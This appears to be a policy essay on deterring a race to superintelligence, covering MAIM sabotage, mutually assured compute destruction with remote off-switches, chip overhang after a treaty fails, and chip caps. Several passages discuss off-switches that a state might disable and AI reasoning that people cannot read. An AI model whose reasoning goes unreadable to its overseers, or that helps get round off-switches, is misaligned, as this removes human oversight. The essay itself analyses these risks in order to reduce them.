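Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals couldn't rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They could disrupt the project, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, companies with weak security, and supply chains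 that a powerful state could block for months or years.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The idea still shocks many people. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news report whose title means "crazy proposal", describes an American expert's call for targeted military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough to superintelligence.

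Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals can see the project, damage it and recognise when it has crossed a red line at which they would act. A fast takeoff and a low compute requirement each make all three harder.

Spies and satellites can follow the construction of a giant data centre for years. In a fast takeoff, though, the decisive change may happen within a few months and only in software. If dangerous training needs only 1,000 chips, the building that houses them may attract no attention.

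A state could protect its data centres from attack by building them underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long. The delay would be a serious handicap in a race between huge sites, but would matter much less for a project that fits in a few shipping containers. Such a project could also keep copies in several places. In a fast takeoff, the developer may already have moved its best model elsewhere by the time rivals attack.

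Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people, as a red line and acting against it. But the share of research that AI does rises gradually, so a rival with incomplete intelligence about a developer would struggle to tell when it had crossed the line. If progress needed little compute, there might also be no large training run to watch for.

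### Critics of deterrence, and the replies

David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, argues that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. Months may still not be enough, since detection and response take seven months in Gan's example. An earlier red line would give states more time, but they would have to threaten force over something less obviously dangerous.

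Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. In the earlier condition for deterrence, this means *L*, the loss from getting caught, is close to zero. If *V* is 20, lowering *L* from 2 to 0.5 raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 91% to 98%.

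Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend resources on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but they largely concede that the threat alone may not prevent a race. A treaty can increase *L* by adding sanctions and the loss of shared technology.

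Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because their AI capabilities are only months apart. But autonomous research could turn a lead of months into a very large one if takeoff is fast and high enough. If capabilities level off early, Wildeford and Delaney are probably right, and states would have much less reason to attack.

They also argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation that supports nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need it, since sabotage stops the project directly. But a nuclear-armed state whose data centres were bombed would be under great pressure to retaliate, so its rivals might hesitate to attack.

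Rehman's group and Jason Ross Arnold also warn that poor intelligence or a sudden advance could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that inspections, regular talks and a known sequence of escalating steps would reduce it. They are right that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the danger. But the measures they recommend amount to much of a treaty, so deterrence is better used to enforce an agreement than to replace one.

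An agreement between the two leading powers might not remove every potential attacker. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it can't compete in AI by other means.

### Making data centres vulnerable on purpose

The AI Futures Project would build the threat of sabotage into Plan A. Under what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, the United States and China would each put their computing capacity within the other's reach. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy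 the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested joint off-switches. Plan A goes further by placing the chips where they would be easy to attack. This could cut the response time from months to hours. It would work only on declared chips, so it wouldn't stop a covert project.

Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a practical objection from a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres because their country is an easy target. Mowshowitz thinks this would not be especially difficult if the economics worked. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, so the host country would be taking a risk.

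In his critique for Forethought, Davidson argues that a few days' delay in detecting a breach could be too long once AI progress is very fast, because the cheater might finish its takeoff, or copy out its model and algorithms, before the attack. He adds that the cheater might protect its data centres with troops or secretly disable the off-switches. He suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres.

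The third problem, which worries Davidson most, is whether a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff, but under Plan A it would discourage the injured party from enforcing the treaty. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. By 2040, mutual destruction would also leave China further behind, because each country would have some chips in storage, out of the other's reach. Davidson calculates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

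To prevent a quick recovery, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. By then, these factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval.

That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a mistake more dangerous. A critic in discussion with the AI Futures Project points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of an AI takeoff might be disputed expert judgement. The critic also fears that a government could destroy the data centres for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy depended less on AI than its rival's.

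As a less drastic option, a government could withhold the "continue" messages for a week while inspectors investigated. Both economies could recover if the alarm proved false, so leaders are more likely to do this than to bomb most of the world's computing capacity. But it depends on off-switches that a determined state can't disable, and engineers haven't yet shown that they can build them.

### What a failed treaty leaves behind

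Davidson's broader criticism is that Plan A would restrain AI research just before a software intelligence explosion but let chips accumulate, creating what he calls "dry tinder". If the treaty failed, developers could use all those chips to drive a much faster takeoff.

In Plan A, the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that every tenfold increase makes a takeoff five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Countries could also immediately adopt published algorithms that the treaty had forbidden them to use. And more countries and companies would have enough chips to start a takeoff.

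If a rival could reach superintelligence within a week, each government would be tempted to cheat first, which could help bring about the agreement's collapse.

A smaller example shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that a treaty stops research for five years while the stock of chips doubles every year from 200 million. Assume that a takeoff would have lasted 12 months when the treaty began. Applied in reverse, Larsen's rule for covert projects makes it six times as fast with ten times the compute:

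*length of takeoff = 12 months ÷ 6^(log₁₀ of the growth in chips)*

| Treaty fails after | Stock of chips | Length of takeoff | Share held by a covert project with 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 200 million | 12 months | 0.25% |
| 1 year | 400 million | 7 months | 0.13% |
| 2 years | 800 million | 4 months | 0.06% |
| 3 years | 1.6 billion | 10 weeks | 0.03% |
| 5 years | 6.4 billion | 25 days | 0.008% |

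After three years, the takeoff would be shorter than the three months that governments need to respond in Gan's example. After five years, Larsen's 80% interval is 16 to 55 days. Nobody has tested the rule on a stock this large, and other limits might slow progress, such as the time needed to train each new model.

Without a treaty, the stock of chips would probably have grown even faster, but the takeoff would have started earlier, when there were fewer chips. A treaty could therefore delay a takeoff and also make it more dangerous.

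How much this matters depends on the danger the treaty was meant to avoid. Davidson notes that if an ordinary takeoff were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, the accumulated chips could create a new danger.

MIRI's halt has a similar weakness because it lets factories keep making AI chips under supervision. Its earlier stopping point would leave more research to do after a collapse, but limiting the number of new chips would make the draft safer in this respect.

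### Capping the chips instead

A treaty could freeze the stock of chips and let software improve slowly. In the example, the world would still have 200 million chips after five years. If the parties also froze software progress, a takeoff would still last 12 months.

The main argument against a cap is that a covert project would matter more. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, 500,000 hidden chips would shrink to 0.008% of it, while under a cap they would remain 0.25%. This is partly why Kokotajlo preferred a world full of monitored AI. But even under a cap, there would be 400 times as many declared chips as hidden ones. If other countries found the project, they could restart their own research with far more chips. His objection is stronger against dismantling the chips altogether.

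Software is a bigger weakness, because a covert project can copy new algorithms but not new chips. If software efficiency tripled each year and everything leaked, then after five years 500,000 hidden chips could do work that would have taken about 120 million chips at the start. Davidson would reduce the leakage by improving security and, as Plan A does, by favouring algorithms that need very large machines. Developers could also design software and chips together, so that the best software ran badly on a covert project's hardware.

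A cap may also make AI less safe. If developers can't get more chips, they might turn to smaller models that reason in a form people can't read, instead of improving models by making them larger while keeping their written reasoning readable. A cap would also limit the economic benefits of AI, which could weaken support for the treaty.

Even so, Davidson leans towards starting with a cap, because governments can relax it later if monitoring proves reliable. If they let chips accumulate and monitoring then fails, they would have to persuade owners to destroy extremely valuable equipment. Larsen also accepts that limits on compute might be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms. The case for a cap is strongest if the treaty is likely to be short-lived, as the nuclear deal with Iran was, and weakest if the treaty seems durable but inspectors can't find hidden chips.

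### Lengthening breakout time

The rules negotiators choose at the beginning can make a collapse less dangerous. The table applies some of these rules to the five-year example, where a takeoff would last 25 days without them.

| Rule | Time from collapse to the end of a takeoff |
|---|---|
| Let the stock of chips grow by only 20% a year | 6 months |
| Make new chips only to replace worn-out ones | 12 months |
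| Require six months' notice to leave, with chips locked in the meantime | 7 months |
| Stop development two years' worth of progress earlier | About 3 months |

The last row assumes that developers would cover the extra distance at ten times the recent pace. The estimate is cautious, because weaker AI would speed up research less.

Arms control treaties often require a state to give notice before it leaves. The 1963 test ban, for example, requires three months. An AI treaty would need to keep the chips locked during the notice period, and a government that seized its own data centres might be able to break the locks. Limits on the number of chips would still help in that case, as would an earlier stopping point.

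Restrictions on publishing algorithms would also lengthen breakout time, particularly for covert projects, but would reduce outside scrutiny. Slow links between groups of chips would add further delay, because a cheater would need time to rewire them. The parties could also keep spare chips in storage under joint guard, so that neither could quickly use them.
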